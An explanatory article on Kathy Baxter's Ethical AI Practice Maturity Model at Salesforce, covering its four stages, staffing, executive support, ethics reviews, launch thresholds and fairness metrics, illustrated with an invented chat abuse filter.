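# Kathy Baxter's Ethical AI Practice Maturity Model

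## What the model is and where it came from

The Ethical AI Practice Maturity Model describes in four stages how a company learns to find and reduce harm from the artificial intelligence it builds or uses. It comes from Kathy Baxter's *AI Ethics Maturity Model*, a short report that Salesforce published in September 2021, when Baxter was principal architect of the company's ethical AI practice. Salesforce sells software that other businesses use to manage their customers, and many of its products use AI to make predictions or recommendations. Baxter uses "ethical AI practice" to mean the people, rules and routines by which a company deals with harm from such systems. She treats "responsible" and "trusted" as equivalent to "ethical" and invites readers to pick their own word.

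In *Time for AI (Ethics) Maturity Model Is Now*, Vakkuri, Jantunen and colleagues (2021) cited a count of at least 84 initiatives that had produced principles or values for AI. They argued that such documents often tell a company what to do but not how to do it. Vakkuri and others had earlier surveyed 211 companies, 106 of which developed AI products, and found that the guidelines had no notable effect on industry practice. Developers agreed that ethics mattered in principle but thought it distant from the problems they faced at work.

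Writing from inside the industry, Baxter observed that virtually every company with an ethical AI team had published principles, including Salesforce. Salesforce's list commits it to AI that is responsible, accountable, transparent, empowering and inclusive. A product manager who reads that list still does not know whom to consult about a doubtful dataset, or whether anyone can hold back a release. Baxter warned that a company that copies generic principles onto its website will probably achieve little more than "ethics washing", which means publishing principles for show while changing little about its conduct.

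Baxter's case to companies is partly commercial. She argues that a working ethical AI practice earns customers' trust and lowers the risk of lawsuits and brand damage. She had some reason to argue in those terms, since 43% of respondents in an industry survey she quotes believed they had no responsibility beyond legal compliance for the ethical management of AI systems that may indirectly affect people's livelihoods.

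### The idea of a maturity model

A maturity model describes the stages through which an organization's ability in some field develops, so that managers can see where they stand and what to do next. Pöppelbuß and Röglinger (2011), in *What Makes a Useful Maturity Model?*, point out that every such model is a theory, because it assumes that organizations change in predictable patterns. The most influential one came from software engineering. In the 1980s several US military software projects ran late and over budget, and in 1986 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began work on a way to judge contractors before the government hired them, which became the Capability Maturity Model. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, describe five levels: initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimizing. Projects at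 the initial level succeed because talented people improvise, while an organization at the optimizing level measures its own work and uses the results to keep improving it. A company must move up one level at a time.

Hundreds of maturity models have followed, in fields ranging from digital government to knowledge management. Baxter does not mention the software model, but her four stages use similar vocabulary: ad hoc; organized and repeatable; managed and sustainable; and optimized and innovative. Earlier in 2021, Vakkuri and colleagues had called for applying maturity models to AI ethics, reasoning that companies used such models but had mostly ignored the ethics guidelines.

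### Baxter and the making of the report

Baxter came to AI ethics from user research, which studies what people need from a product and how they use it. She started at Oracle in 1998, also worked at eBay, and spent a decade at Google before joining Salesforce in 2015. A year later, when Salesforce began developing chatbots, she warned that bad actors could manipulate them into producing harmful content, according to The Female Quotient's *Kathy Baxter*. In 2018 she wrote a description for an ethics job and sent it to the company's chief scientist, who took it to the chief executive, Marc Benioff. She was in the role six days later, according to Business Insider India's *How Salesforce's AI ethics chief pitched her own job* (2019).

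Baxter is still at Salesforce. The World Economic Forum's page *Kathy Baxter* lists her as vice president and principal architect for responsible AI and technology. In November 2024, Salesforce's media page gave the same title without "vice president". She has also been a visiting fellow at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that publishes guidance on AI risk.

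The model's first stage closely resembles Baxter's own career. In that stage, an employee asks awkward questions about a product, finds allies, and eventually makes this work a full-time job.

The rest of the model draws on a wider group of people, though it is hard to tell how much wider. Baxter writes that she and Yoav Schlesinger, her colleague in the ethical AI practice, spent time "in self-reflection" and talked to peers at other large US enterprise technology companies (firms that sell mainly to other businesses) that had built teams of their own. She does not say which companies these were, how many there were, how the conversations were conducted or what she and Schlesinger asked, so a reader cannot separate the steps that several companies had in common from those that only Salesforce took. She also does not offer a way to score a company against the stages.

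This is thin by the standards of maturity models. Pöppelbuß and Röglinger list a documented design process and the extent of testing among the basic information any maturity model should include. The 1993 software model drew on more than six years of experience and contributions from hundreds of reviewers, as its developers report in *The Capability Maturity Model for Software*. At Microsoft, Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023) based their *Responsible AI Maturity Model* on interviews and focus groups with over 90 specialists and practitioners.

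Baxter was writing a short guide for practitioners, not a research paper. By 2021, few people had built an ethical AI practice, so the judgment of two people who had done so has some value. But her evidence comes only from large American software vendors, while her guide is meant for any company that creates or implements AI, including hospitals, banks and ten-person start-ups.

### The four stages

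The chart in Baxter's report gives each stage a handful of marks by which to recognize it.

| Stage | Marks in Baxter's chart |
|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Someone asks "Should we do this?" and not just "Can we do this?"; informal advocacy spreads awareness; sympathetic teams carry out occasional reviews and risk assessments |
| Organized and repeatable | Executives commit to the practice; the company agrees on principles and guidelines; it builds a team of diverse experts; it educates staff company-wide; it adds ethics reviews to existing reviews, often at the end of development |
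| Managed and sustainable | Teams consider ethics from the beginning of product development and hold reviews throughout a product's life; the company builds or buys tools to assess and mitigate bias; it chooses metrics to track progress and, through regular audits, the effects of products already on the market |
| Optimized and innovative | Product and engineering teams work with privacy, accessibility and legal staff on inclusive design from end to end; product plans and budgets formally include ethical features and the repair of ethical debt; poor ethics metrics block a launch |

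A bias assessment measures whether a dataset or model treats groups of people differently. Baxter adapted the term "ethical debt" from "technical debt," which programmers use for the extra work that a shortcut creates later. Ethical debt means ethics problems in a released product that the company has formally logged and still has to fix.

The biggest change from the top of the table to the bottom is in how much power the people doing the work have. At the ad hoc stage, a lone advocate can only persuade. By the last stage, a bad enough result can keep a product off the market even if the team that built it disagrees.

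### Description or roadmap

Salesforce has presented these stages both as a description of how practices develop and as a guide to building one. In its announcement, Salesforce (2021) called the model "a descriptive analysis of how practices start and develop over time", but also recommended it to advocates who need to know "what to do, in what order, and why". In the report, Baxter offers "a roadmap" for companies that want to build a practice.

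Even if every company Baxter and Schlesinger consulted passed through these stages in this order, the model could still be a poor guide. They chose peers who had succeeded in building a team, so companies where an employee spoke up and nobody listened are missing. If the advocates there also started discussion groups and gave informal talks, as Baxter recommends, then those steps do not explain why some practices grew and others failed. It is plausible that companies at the later stages release less harmful products, but Baxter reports no outcomes that would show this.

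The order of the stages may also owe a lot to when the model was written. Many of the teams that existed in 2021 had begun with employees who first had to convince their superiors that there was a problem. Baxter notes that this was already changing: more executives were starting teams themselves, and companies without an internal advocate were looking to hire one from outside. Such a company can begin at the organized and repeatable stage. Even Salesforce fits the sequence only loosely. In a 2020 account of its own work, Salesforce starts with Benioff, who wanted AI that customers could trust, and says he inspired Baxter. Salesforce also described its progress there as "a non-linear process", a year before the report presented that progress as a linear sequence.

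The tension between the two claims is clearest in the timing of ethics reviews. The chart lists reviews at the end of development as one mark of the organized and repeatable stage. Baxter advises against them in her text on that stage, because a team that learns of a problem just before launch has little time to fix it, and biased training data are very hard to remedy once engineers have built the model. The chart is probably right as history, since late reviews are the easiest kind to introduce, but a company that followed it as a set of instructions would adopt a practice that Baxter wants companies to avoid.

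None of this is unique to Baxter. Pöppelbuß and Röglinger recount long-standing criticisms that maturity models are "step-by-step recipes" with little empirical foundation, and that they overlook the possibility of several equally good paths. One of the earliest maturity models, Richard Nolan's 1973 account of how computing grows inside organizations, prompted much research with conflicting results. Managers and academics still adopted it widely because they found it useful.

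Pöppelbuß and Röglinger also ask more of a model that gives advice than of one that only helps a company assess its present state. (They call that assessment a "descriptive" use, whereas Salesforce's "descriptive analysis" is closer to a history.) A model that gives advice should list improvements for each level and help a company choose among them based on its aims and circumstances. Baxter suggests plenty of improvements but says much less about how to choose, although she does say that the right structure for an ethics team depends on things like the company's size, its culture and the number of product teams that build AI. Many models fall short in giving advice. *Maturity Models in Business Process Management*, a review of ten models from another field, found that they were good enough for describing a company's state but hardly met the requirements for advising it.

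Some steps in Baxter's order would have to follow others at any company. A company needs a way to score its products before it can block a launch over a low score, and Baxter herself says that the metrics of the managed and sustainable stage make launch thresholds possible in the next one. A company also has to agree on its principles before staff can learn them. Other steps could come in a different order. An engineer can run a bias assessment long before the company has trained all its staff, and a lawyer can join the design work before anyone has bought a tool. The sensible way to use the model is to keep its order where one step needs another, and to treat the rest as a record of what Salesforce and some of its peers happened to do.

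Baxter wrote that the model "will change as our understanding and practice develops", and she hoped that others would help to develop the field. Salesforce hosts the 2021 report on its AI research site and appears not to have published a revised edition. Innovation Leader's *Salesforce Ethical AI Maturity Model* (2024) also offers a copy for download.

Salesforce's newer *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* lists accuracy, safety, honesty, empowerment and sustainability as the principles for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Baxter's examples in 2021 were mostly biased datasets and facial recognition. Her model doesn't cover agents, so a company that deploys them must decide for itself what to measure before launch and what result should stop the launch.

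## Winning executive support and staffing the team

Baxter's first stage, ad hoc, needs no budget. An employee notices something wrong, perhaps a skewed dataset at work or news of a biased system at another company, and asks "Should we do this?" Baxter suggests that the employee open a discussion group on the company's internal social network, give informal talks and look for like-minded people at conferences and meetups. The employee then reviews products for willing teams and adds each success to a portfolio of "wins" that helps persuade other teams and managers. Baxter warns that building trust among leaders can take a year or more before the company creates and fills a formal post.

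In 2016, while still a user researcher at Salesforce, Baxter began helping the teams behind Einstein, the company's AI product line, spot ethical risks. In a typical finding that Salesforce describes, customers did not trust a prediction unless they understood the reasons for it. Data scientists wanted to see every factor in the model, while a sales rep might be overwhelmed by that much detail, so each product needed its own kind of explanation. Such advice improves a product, so it is easy to see why teams welcomed it. Salesforce gave Baxter the full-time job in 2018, after two years of this work.

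Other advocates have worked in much the same way. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. One rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Product teams were mostly friendly, but the interviewees put their effort into the teams that cared and sometimes gave up on the others, which is the weakness of working with volunteers. A director at one large company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

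Advocacy can also harm the advocate. Baxter asks companies not to penalize ethics staff for raising risks, but she does so in her account of the second stage, when those staff already have formal posts. First-stage advocates still have ordinary jobs and targets to meet. Ali and colleagues interviewed a man who had started his company's AI ethics work and then left because he expected to become a whistle-blower with no protection. Several interviewees thought the danger was greater for people from marginalized groups, and cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported. An advocate would be wise to get a manager's written agreement that the work counts as part of the job before the first difficult review.

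When the company is ready to create a post, it can promote the advocate or hire from outside. Baxter mentions both options without recommending either. The advocate knows the products and has the working relationships across the company that ethics staff depend on heavily. An outsider has to build those relationships from scratch but can arrive with a senior title, which also matters. The man who quit complained that people in his position had to tell teams to stop a launch but were often too junior to make that decision.

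Salesforce did both: it promoted Baxter, and by the end of 2018 it had also hired Paula Goldman from the investment firm Omidyar Network as its first chief ethical and humane use officer. Goldman had already served on the advisory council of the office she came to lead. A company that can afford only one post should probably promote its advocate, if it has one, and give that person a senior sponsor, because an executive can give an insider authority in a day, while an outsider may need a year or two to learn who will help.

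### What brings executives in

Executive buy-in means that senior leaders show their commitment to the practice by giving it money, positions and authority. A company can create the positions without providing the money or authority. One woman in Ali and colleagues' study said leaders must have given her team some support, or it would not have existed. But to be effective, the team also needed people to label data, mandatory reviews early in development and the authority to require changes before a launch.

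*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. It identifies four main ways to persuade leaders: make the work less laborious, appeal to long-term profit and reputation, show that customers want it, or point to regulation. Baxter relies mostly on profit, reputation and legal risk. Many practitioners use the profit argument, but according to several of the studies, it turns ethics into a branding exercise that companies drop as soon as it is no longer profitable.

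It can also set an impossible standard of proof. An intern in Ali and colleagues' study had to show that his company would lose more money by allowing harmful activity on its platform than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong. Narrower arguments are easier to win. At some companies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers were visibly asking for it. The threat of regulation is especially persuasive where a company has established legal and compliance departments, and advocates can now cite the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft when Baxter wrote.

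A less orderly series of events moved Salesforce's executives. In March 2018, the company took on US Customs and Border Protection as a customer, supplying tools for recruiting and communications. That June, while the agency was separating migrant children from their parents, more than 650 employees signed a letter asking Benioff to reconsider the contract, according to Fortune's *Marc Benioff Is ‘Proud’ of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018). Benioff called the separations immoral but kept the contract, saying Salesforce's software had no part in them. The company pledged $1 million to help the families. RAICES, a migrant aid group, refused $250,000 from Salesforce because the company would not drop the contract, Fortune (2018) reported in July. Also that month, Benioff announced an Office of Ethical and Humane Use to cover all of Salesforce's technology,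 not just its AI.

The World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), a case study of the office, says the letter prompted its creation. Benioff did not want to play "ethics whack-a-mole" with one controversy after another and preferred a central office that could anticipate them. Two of the study's four lead authors worked for Salesforce, and the company also paid for two full-time employees on loan to the Forum to lead the wider project. Salesforce had an obvious interest in appearing to listen to its staff. The dates still fit this account, since the protest led to a company-wide office within weeks, while Baxter's advocacy took about two years to produce a post for one person.

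Baxter's report does not mention the letter, though public embarrassment did much to persuade executives at Salesforce. Her first stage would instead lead a reader to expect small successes to win executives over gradually. The protesters also got only part of what they wanted. One person who helped write the letter recalled that they had asked for ethical use policies, better design processes and a review of the contract. Salesforce created the office but kept the border agency as a customer. Advocates can prepare a job description and a budget in advance, so that both are ready if a scandal makes executives suddenly want them.

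In October 2018, three months after Benioff's announcement, Salesforce had an outside firm survey 2,400 US consumers, 93% of whom said that companies have a responsibility to look beyond profit and improve society. The survey helped Salesforce make a commercial case for a commitment that its chief executive had already made. But it is weak evidence of what consumers will buy, because respondents could agree without spending anything.

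### Writing the principles

Once executives are on board, Baxter's second stage, organized and repeatable, begins with a set of principles. Baxter warns that copying a generic set risks ethics washing, even though it takes only an afternoon and, as she concedes, companies' lists overlap heavily. A company that spends a year writing its own may end up with much the same words, but the people who negotiate them have to discuss how their products could hurt someone, and they find it harder to disown the result.

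According to Salesforce's *Trusted AI Principles*, the company began work on its AI principles in 2018 and spent a year collecting comments from staff at every level, in departments from engineering and data science to legal and marketing. Executives including Benioff and Keith Block, his co-chief executive at the time, then approved the principles.

Salesforce used an easier process to choose the new office's broader principles on how customers may use its technology. A few members of its Office of Equality and a team of ethics consultants drew up a shortlist from international human rights agreements. The company then surveyed all 30,000 employees, asking them to rank the candidates. This produced five principles: human rights, privacy, safety, honesty and inclusion. A small company could do the same in a few weeks by borrowing the text and letting its staff decide what matters most, although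 ranking a list commits people to less than arguing over it does.

Neither method guarantees much. In studies from 2024 and 2025, Deng and colleagues still found practitioners who could not turn their company's policies into steps that fitted their daily work. A company should judge its principles by whether a product manager can use them to decide a real case, and it could test the draft on a few past cases before anyone signs it.

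### Whom to hire and where to put them

Baxter recommends a team with professional experience in:

- human rights
- ethics and philosophy
- user research
- AI and data science
- policy and regulation
- product and program management

Baxter also wants the team to be diverse in race, age, gender identity, sexual orientation and background, because "different value systems require different mechanisms for fair decision-making". She says a diverse team yields better outcomes but gives no evidence.

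The review by Deng and colleagues gives some support to the professional part of the list. Engineers often cannot explain fairness test results to managers or lawyers, and people trained in ethics, law or design struggle to turn a policy into instructions engineers can follow. User researchers, designers and program managers often end up as go-betweens. A first hire who can talk to both sides may therefore be more useful than a specialist in either, and Baxter's background in user research fits that description well.

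Few companies can fill the whole list. Baxter recommends finding enthusiasts in other departments and training them more deeply, so that they can act as the team's "eyes and ears" and give colleagues minimal guidance day to day. Salesforce also draws on an advisory council of human rights advocates, AI ethics researchers and other outsiders, along with its own executives and front-line staff. It pays the outsiders and the more junior employees for their time.

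The company must also decide where to place its ethics staff. A central team can apply the same standard to every product and is harder for any single product manager to pressure. But it is always small relative to the company. The director who had never consulted his company's fairness team explained that a small team could not keep auditing every product. Ethicists placed inside product teams hear about problems early and understand the product, but someone else sets their deadlines and budgets, and that person usually wants to launch.

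In Baxter's hub-and-spoke team, a central group owns the standards and designs new processes, while individual ethicists work inside the product teams. She says a company may adopt this structure in the last stage of her model, "optimized and innovative", after it has built a large central team. The structure would make little sense for a company with one AI product, but a company with thirty, each with its own customers and risks, has little reason to wait until the last stage to place its first ethicist in a product team.

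In 2018 Salesforce's policy specialists belonged to the Office of Equality, its accessibility specialists to the user experience department, and Baxter's ethical AI practice to the AI research group. By 2021 the company had brought them together under Goldman, inside the organization that builds its products. The World Economic Forum explains that the merged team could pool its resources and influence product design more directly.

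### Pay, budgets and the final say

That move makes one of Baxter's rules harder to keep. She writes that companies should not evaluate ethics staff on product launches or revenue, or penalize them for trying to stop a launch, because "Independence is required for honesty and integrity." Her reasoning is sound, since a reviewer whose bonus depends on shipping the product has a reason to find it harmless. Ali and colleagues describe companies where promotion depends on such targets.

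But Baxter does not say who should decide the ethics staff's pay and budget instead. If the head of product does, the rule does not protect them in practice, because an executive who never mentions launches in a performance review can still turn down next year's request for two more people. Goldman's position shows the difficulty. The website for Goldman's *Manage the Machine* (2026), a guide to using AI at work, lists her as both chief ethical and humane use officer and executive vice president of product. Holding both titles gives her influence over what Salesforce builds, but it also makes her part of the management whose products her staff must judge.

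Salesforce has some safeguards. Every quarter, the ethics office reports on its progress to the executive leadership team and meets with the board committee that deals with privacy and ethical use. A company could go further by having such a committee approve the ethics budget and by requiring the chief executive's signature before anyone dismisses or demotes a member of the team. Baxter doesn't propose these measures, but her rule needs something like them.

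Independence has a drawback, because colleagues can politely ignore staff who have no stake in the company's main goals. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had been advised early on that a single ethics target among the chief executive's top metrics "would have just changed everything." A company can keep revenue targets away from its ethicists and still give ethics targets to the people who build its products.

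Even a well-protected team at Salesforce can only recommend a policy. When the case study appeared, the advisory council helped shape the team's recommendations, and the company's two chief executives made the final decisions. The results of this arrangement include a ban on customers using Salesforce's platform to sell assault weapons online to individuals. In other cases, the same executives may have to weigh the ethics policy against conflicting commercial interests.

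The 2018 dispute returned in February 2026, when over 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding that Benioff stop doing business with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff’s insensitive ICE comment* (2026). They objected to press reports that Salesforce had offered the agency AI to help it hire 10,000 agents and vet tips from the public. They also argued that ICE's use of Agentforce, Salesforce's system of AI agents, could violate the company's own policies on ethical use, as TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave* reported. More than twice as many people signed as in 2018, and this time they could appeal to company rules that the office had given them, but Benioff still made the decision about the customer.

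### When support is withdrawn

Baxter's chart shows only progress toward maturity, but several technology companies cut back their ethics teams soon after she published it. Twitter dismissed most of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft disbanded its ethics and society team in early 2023, though it kept other staff who worked on responsible AI. A team can lose executive support when the executives who gave it leave. Twitter's new owner, for example, had made none of the old management's promises.

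More recent evidence is mixed. Deng and colleagues found that studies published since 2023 describe more specialized jobs and more routine procedures than earlier studies, in which the work often depended on a single advocate. Yet more than 120 of their 161 studies report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Teams are badly understaffed, jobs for designers and policy specialists are often insecure, and many practitioners burn out. Start-ups find the work even harder to support. Most of the studies rest on interviews, largely with people in the United States and Europe, and staff who feel neglected may be more willing to be interviewed. But the complaint has stayed much the same since 2019.

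Even without layoffs, a reorganization can cut an ethicist off from colleagues whose trust took months to earn, and technology companies reorganize often. The intern who had to prove the cost of harm had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects his predecessors had already tried.

The model gives managers no way to notice a decline in staffing. A company could lose half its ethics staff and still show every sign of the organized and repeatable stage, since it would still have principles, training, reviews and some sort of team. Compulsory reviews and written records of past decisions are likely to survive a change of boss better than goodwill does, which is a reason to introduce them early, while executives are still enthusiastic. Anyone judging a practice from outside should ask how many people worked in it two years ago and who can cut their jobs.

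## Putting ethics reviews and launch limits into product development

Ethics reviews become compulsory in the third stage of Baxter's model, "managed and sustainable." Management then requires product teams to hold workshops, run tests and write documents at fixed points in a product's development. Baxter arranges this work in five steps: scope, review, test, mitigate, and launch and monitor.

To illustrate each step, suppose a company that sells chat software wants to add a filter that hides abusive messages.

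### From first idea to release

At the scoping step, the team asks whether the filter should exist, whom it is for, what the team is assuming and which risks the team already knows about. It might assume, for example, that everyone who writes abuse uses much the same words. The team can easily drop or change the idea at this point because nobody has built anything.

In the review step, a team considers whom the product will affect and whom it leaves out. The main tool is the consequence scanning workshop, a format from the British think tank Doteveryone in which a team considers its product's possible effects, intended or not. Salesforce based its Build with Intention workshop on this format. According to the World Economic Forum, people from product, engineering, research and design work through the unintended effects together and write a plan to address the risks before launch. In a workshop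 on the filter, someone should point out that people writing in a second language can sound blunt, and that the filter might flag bluntness as abuse. User researchers can then check that guess with customers.

Testing comes next, starting with a bias assessment of the data and then of the trained model. The team counts how many of its training messages come from second-language writers, and later compares the filter's mistakes across groups. It also has to check where the labels came from. In 2023 Baxter told TechRepublic that COMPAS, an American tool for judging whether an offender is likely to commit another crime, really predicted who was likely to be arrested again. The filter would have a similar flaw if its labels recorded what past moderators had deleted, since the moderators may have misread second-language writers too. A bias assessment that treated those labels as correct would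 miss the problem.

In ethical red teaming, testers try to make the product cause harm. Salesforce tests for both deliberate attacks and biased or harmful results that ordinary users get by accident. For the filter, one tester might spell insults with numbers to slip them through, while another might write harmless complaints in clumsy English. Salesforce automates part of this work by generating random variations of attacks that have already succeeded and checking which variations also succeed. Baxter's testing step also includes community feedback, which here means feedback from second-language writers.

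To mitigate the problems it has found, the team might add more second-language messages to the training data, retrain the filter and check whether it meets the launch threshold, the minimum result required for release. Baxter also lists support inside the product, which could be a note beside each hidden message explaining that the filter makes mistakes.

At launch, the company publishes a model card, a short public document on what the model is for, how the company tested it and where it fails. Baxter thinks a company can honestly report only which kinds of bias it looked for, how it measured them, what it found and what it did about them. After launch, the company keeps logs, collects feedback and repeats its assessments, because lab results only approximate what will happen to customers. People also need a way to seek redress. A sender whose message disappears should be able to appeal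 to a human, and the company should count successful appeals by group. If the company then sells the filter in Japan or Mexico, it has to assess the risks there again. Baxter warns that a process designed around American users will miss some of them.

### Who needs which training

Few of the people involved need to know all of this. Baxter would teach everyone who works on AI the company's principles and its restrictions on customers. Salesforce, for example, bars customers from using its image-recognition AI to recognize faces. Perhaps only the engineers and data scientists who build models need to learn how to measure and reduce bias. Product managers and designers need examples from their own work and need to know when to call in an ethicist. Baxter wants them to do so for moderate- and high-risk products, without overwhelming the ethics team with requests about harmless ones.

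She also advises companies to limit mandatory training, because employees already have plenty. A product manager working on the filter knows enough to prevent the main problem if they remember to ask who wrote the training messages, even if they can't calculate an error rate.

### Late reviews and ethical debt

The product manager has to ask that question early. A team that learns during scoping that it has too few second-language messages can collect more, but one that learns this a week before launch must find and label new messages, retrain the filter and repeat every test, perhaps after the sales department has promised customers a date. Baxter therefore advises against the late reviews in her own chart, though she concedes that a company may have to block a few launches before its teams accept earlier reviews.

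Salesforce ran into the same problem when making its products usable by people with disabilities. Its *Responsible AI in practice* reports that developers often learned of accessibility problems late, when they were harder to fix. The company has since built automatic checks into the tools developers use every day.

A team that releases a product with a known ethical problem takes on ethical debt. Baxter thinks this can cost far more than ordinary technical debt, because the company may need new training data or may have to remove a feature that customers already use. Someone has to record the problem, give it an owner and a deadline, and state which test result would show that it is fixed. In the last stage of Baxter's model, "optimized and innovative", the product plan also includes the repair and assigns staff and money to it. Otherwise, the team has to choose between the repair and new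 features every quarter, and will usually choose the features.

By February 2025, Salesforce was filing ethics risks as "bugs" in the system its engineers use to track software faults. Each bug gets an owner and a severity score that sets the deadline for fixing it, and an unresolved bug can delay or block a launch. This is probably the best idea in Salesforce's later reports for another company to copy, because engineers already know how to handle bugs.

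Salesforce also described a case that looks like ethical debt, though it didn't use the term. Its sales development agent writes emails to potential customers and, by default, sends them after a delay so that a sales manager can read them first. But the software stored each email in its recipient's record, and managers could not easily see what the agent was doing overall. The ethics staff recorded this weakness and worked with the product teams to add improvements to the product plan, and Salesforce began developing dashboards for managers.

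A short list of debts is not necessarily a good sign. A company that never runs a bias assessment has nothing to log.

### A launch threshold at work

The invented filter is now ready for its bias assessment. The team tests three versions on harmless messages, one each from 2,000 native writers and 500 second-language writers. The company's launch threshold requires that the percentages of messages wrongly flagged in the two groups differ by no more than 2 points.

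| Version of the invented filter | Native writers wrongly flagged | Second-language writers wrongly flagged | Gap in points | Abuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 35 of 500 (7%) | 5 | 10% |
| Retrained | 50 of 2,000 (2.5%) | 25 of 500 (5%) | 2.5 | 10% |
| Less sensitive | 20 of 2,000 (1%) | 15 of 500 (3%) | 2 | 30% |

The original version clearly fails. Retraining halves the gap, but the filter still fails by half a point. Three fewer mistakes among the second-language writers would have let it pass, and with only 500 people in that group, luck could easily account for three mistakes. A standard 95% margin of error puts the true gap between about 0.5 and 4.5 points. The company should test more second-language writers before debating a half-point difference.

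If the company has to decide now, it can block the launch or release the retrained filter and log the gap as ethical debt. The better choice depends on what happens to a flagged message. If a moderator checks it within minutes and restores it when the filter is wrong, release is defensible, because the filter catches 90% of abuse and a delay would leave people exposed to that abuse. If the filter suspends accounts automatically, the company should block the launch. In Baxter's chart, poor metrics block a launch, but she doesn't say who may grant an exception. A company should settle that in advance, because otherwise teams with deadlines will offer to log the debt so they can launch.

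The less sensitive version passes, but it lets through 30 of every 100 abusive messages instead of 10, and the threshold doesn't account for the people who receive them. The improvement is doubtful even for second-language writers, who are now three times as likely as native writers to be wrongly flagged, compared with twice as likely under the retrained version. If the company had set its threshold as a ratio between the two groups' rates, the retrained version would have ranked higher.

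Baxter warns that people can manipulate metrics and advises against basing a launch decision on only one metric, or even a few. This can happen without anyone cheating, since an engineer told to close the gap may simply try changing the sensitivity setting first. The company could add a second limit, such as a 15% cap on missed abuse. All three versions would then fail, which seems right because none of them is very good.

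No general rule can set launch thresholds for every AI product, so each product needs its own. Baxter told TechRepublic that AI is unlike a food additive, which a regulator can declare safe below a certain concentration. The people who approve a launch also need to understand what the thresholds leave out.

### What equal error rates can hide

Even closing the gap in error rates completely may not make the harm equal. Baxter gives the example of a facial recognition system that makes mistakes equally often for every gender and skin tone. If it misidentifies an innocent Black man and an innocent white woman, they may still have very different experiences, because the harm depends on what people do with the mistake. She is right, and this is why she wants companies to monitor harm after release and offer redress.

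Equal error rates can also leave flags less reliable for one group than for another. For example, a filter might catch 90% of abuse and wrongly flag 2% of harmless messages in each of two groups. If 100 of every 1,000 messages in the first group are abusive, the filter correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 18, so five in six flags are right. If only 10 of every 1,000 messages in the second group are abusive, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags about 20, so fewer than one in three flags is right. A moderator who trusts every flag equally will treat the second group unfairly. As long as the groups have different rates of abuse and the filter raises some false alarms, no adjustment can equalize both the error rates and the reliability of the flags.

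This is a good reason for Baxter's rule that a company should never claim a model is completely fair, and a stronger one than her own. She writes that any model that appears entirely free of bias "will suffer from overfitting", meaning that it has learned the quirks of its training data and will do worse on new data. That can happen, for instance when a team keeps adjusting a model until the gap disappears on one set of messages. But a useless filter that never flags anything also shows no gap in wrongful flags, and it hasn't overfitted. Two groups can also get equal results in a small test by chance. A team that finds no gap therefore has reason to test again on fresh data.

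### Activity and results at Salesforce

In 2022 the World Economic Forum described how Salesforce had built some of these steps into its regular planning. Every team and employee writes a planning document called a V2MOM (vision, values, methods, obstacles and measures), which everyone in the company can read. Ethics and inclusion had been part of the company's top goal for several years. The ethics staff also suggested goals for product teams to adopt, such as submitting a feature for ethics review, publishing a model card when a model goes on general sale, or checking how well a model works for people of different ages, genders and locations.

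New employees in technology, marketing and product jobs had to attend a boot camp, and its ethics session reached 4,900 people in two years. This is an attendance figure and doesn't measure whether any of them later spotted a biased dataset. The suggested goals have much the same limit, since a team can publish a model card for a bad model. The check across ages, genders and locations comes closest to measuring a result, especially as it came with a commitment to reduce any risks found.

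Salesforce's later figures also mostly count activity. According to its *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report*, the company reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 features for customers in the year to January 2026. An automated system sorts the requests by risk, and specialists examine the riskier ones. Salesforce also expects product teams to complete a responsible AI attestation before deployment, which leaves a record that an auditor can check. These are signs of a working routine, but they don't show how many reviews changed a product or stopped a launch.

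Salesforce's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, submitted to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that testing before launch helped the company cut toxic, biased or unsafe outputs in one AI marketing feature by 35%. Baxter calls for this kind of figure in her model, but readers would also need to know how common such outputs were originally and whether the improvement lasted once customers used the feature.

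Individual cases show more clearly what a review can do. In one, Salesforce examined an agent that takes complaints from the public for government bodies. Reviewers worried that agencies would use the default settings and that the agent would mishandle reports of abuse. The company restricted the sensitive types of complaint, let people reach a human at any point and removed the ready-made configurations, so that each agency has to set the agent up deliberately. Removing them makes the product less convenient for buyers, so the review evidently had some influence. Salesforce says the result is safer but gives no figures.

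### Agents built on another company's model

The complaint agent also shows how responsibility has spread across more companies since 2021. Baxter's lifecycle suits a company that trains its own model on its own data, but today a customer may configure an agent on Salesforce's platform that runs on a third company's language model. In July 2024 Baxter told Tech Brew that generative AI has many of the same risks as older predictive AI, "but on steroids", along with new ones such as invented facts.

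Salesforce's *How we build trusted AI* describes the company's current review in five steps: intake, triage, review, testing and implementation. These resemble Baxter's 2021 steps, with the addition of triage, which determines how much scrutiny each product gets. But Salesforce can review only what it sells. It cannot know everything a customer will ask an agent to do, and it lets customers adjust the safeguards and the amount of human oversight to suit their use and tolerance for risk, as it explains in its principles for agents.

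The scoping and review steps therefore carry over to the customer almost unchanged. A hospital or a bank knows better than any supplier who will use its agent and how a mistake would harm them. It must also ask which actions the agent may take without approval, a question that rarely arose with models that only made predictions. Some answers come from the supplier's rules. The summary of Salesforce's second annual report on trusted AI, *Trust in the Era of Agents*, describes a ban on using the company's AI to give people individualized medical, legal or financial advice unless a qualified professional has reviewed it.

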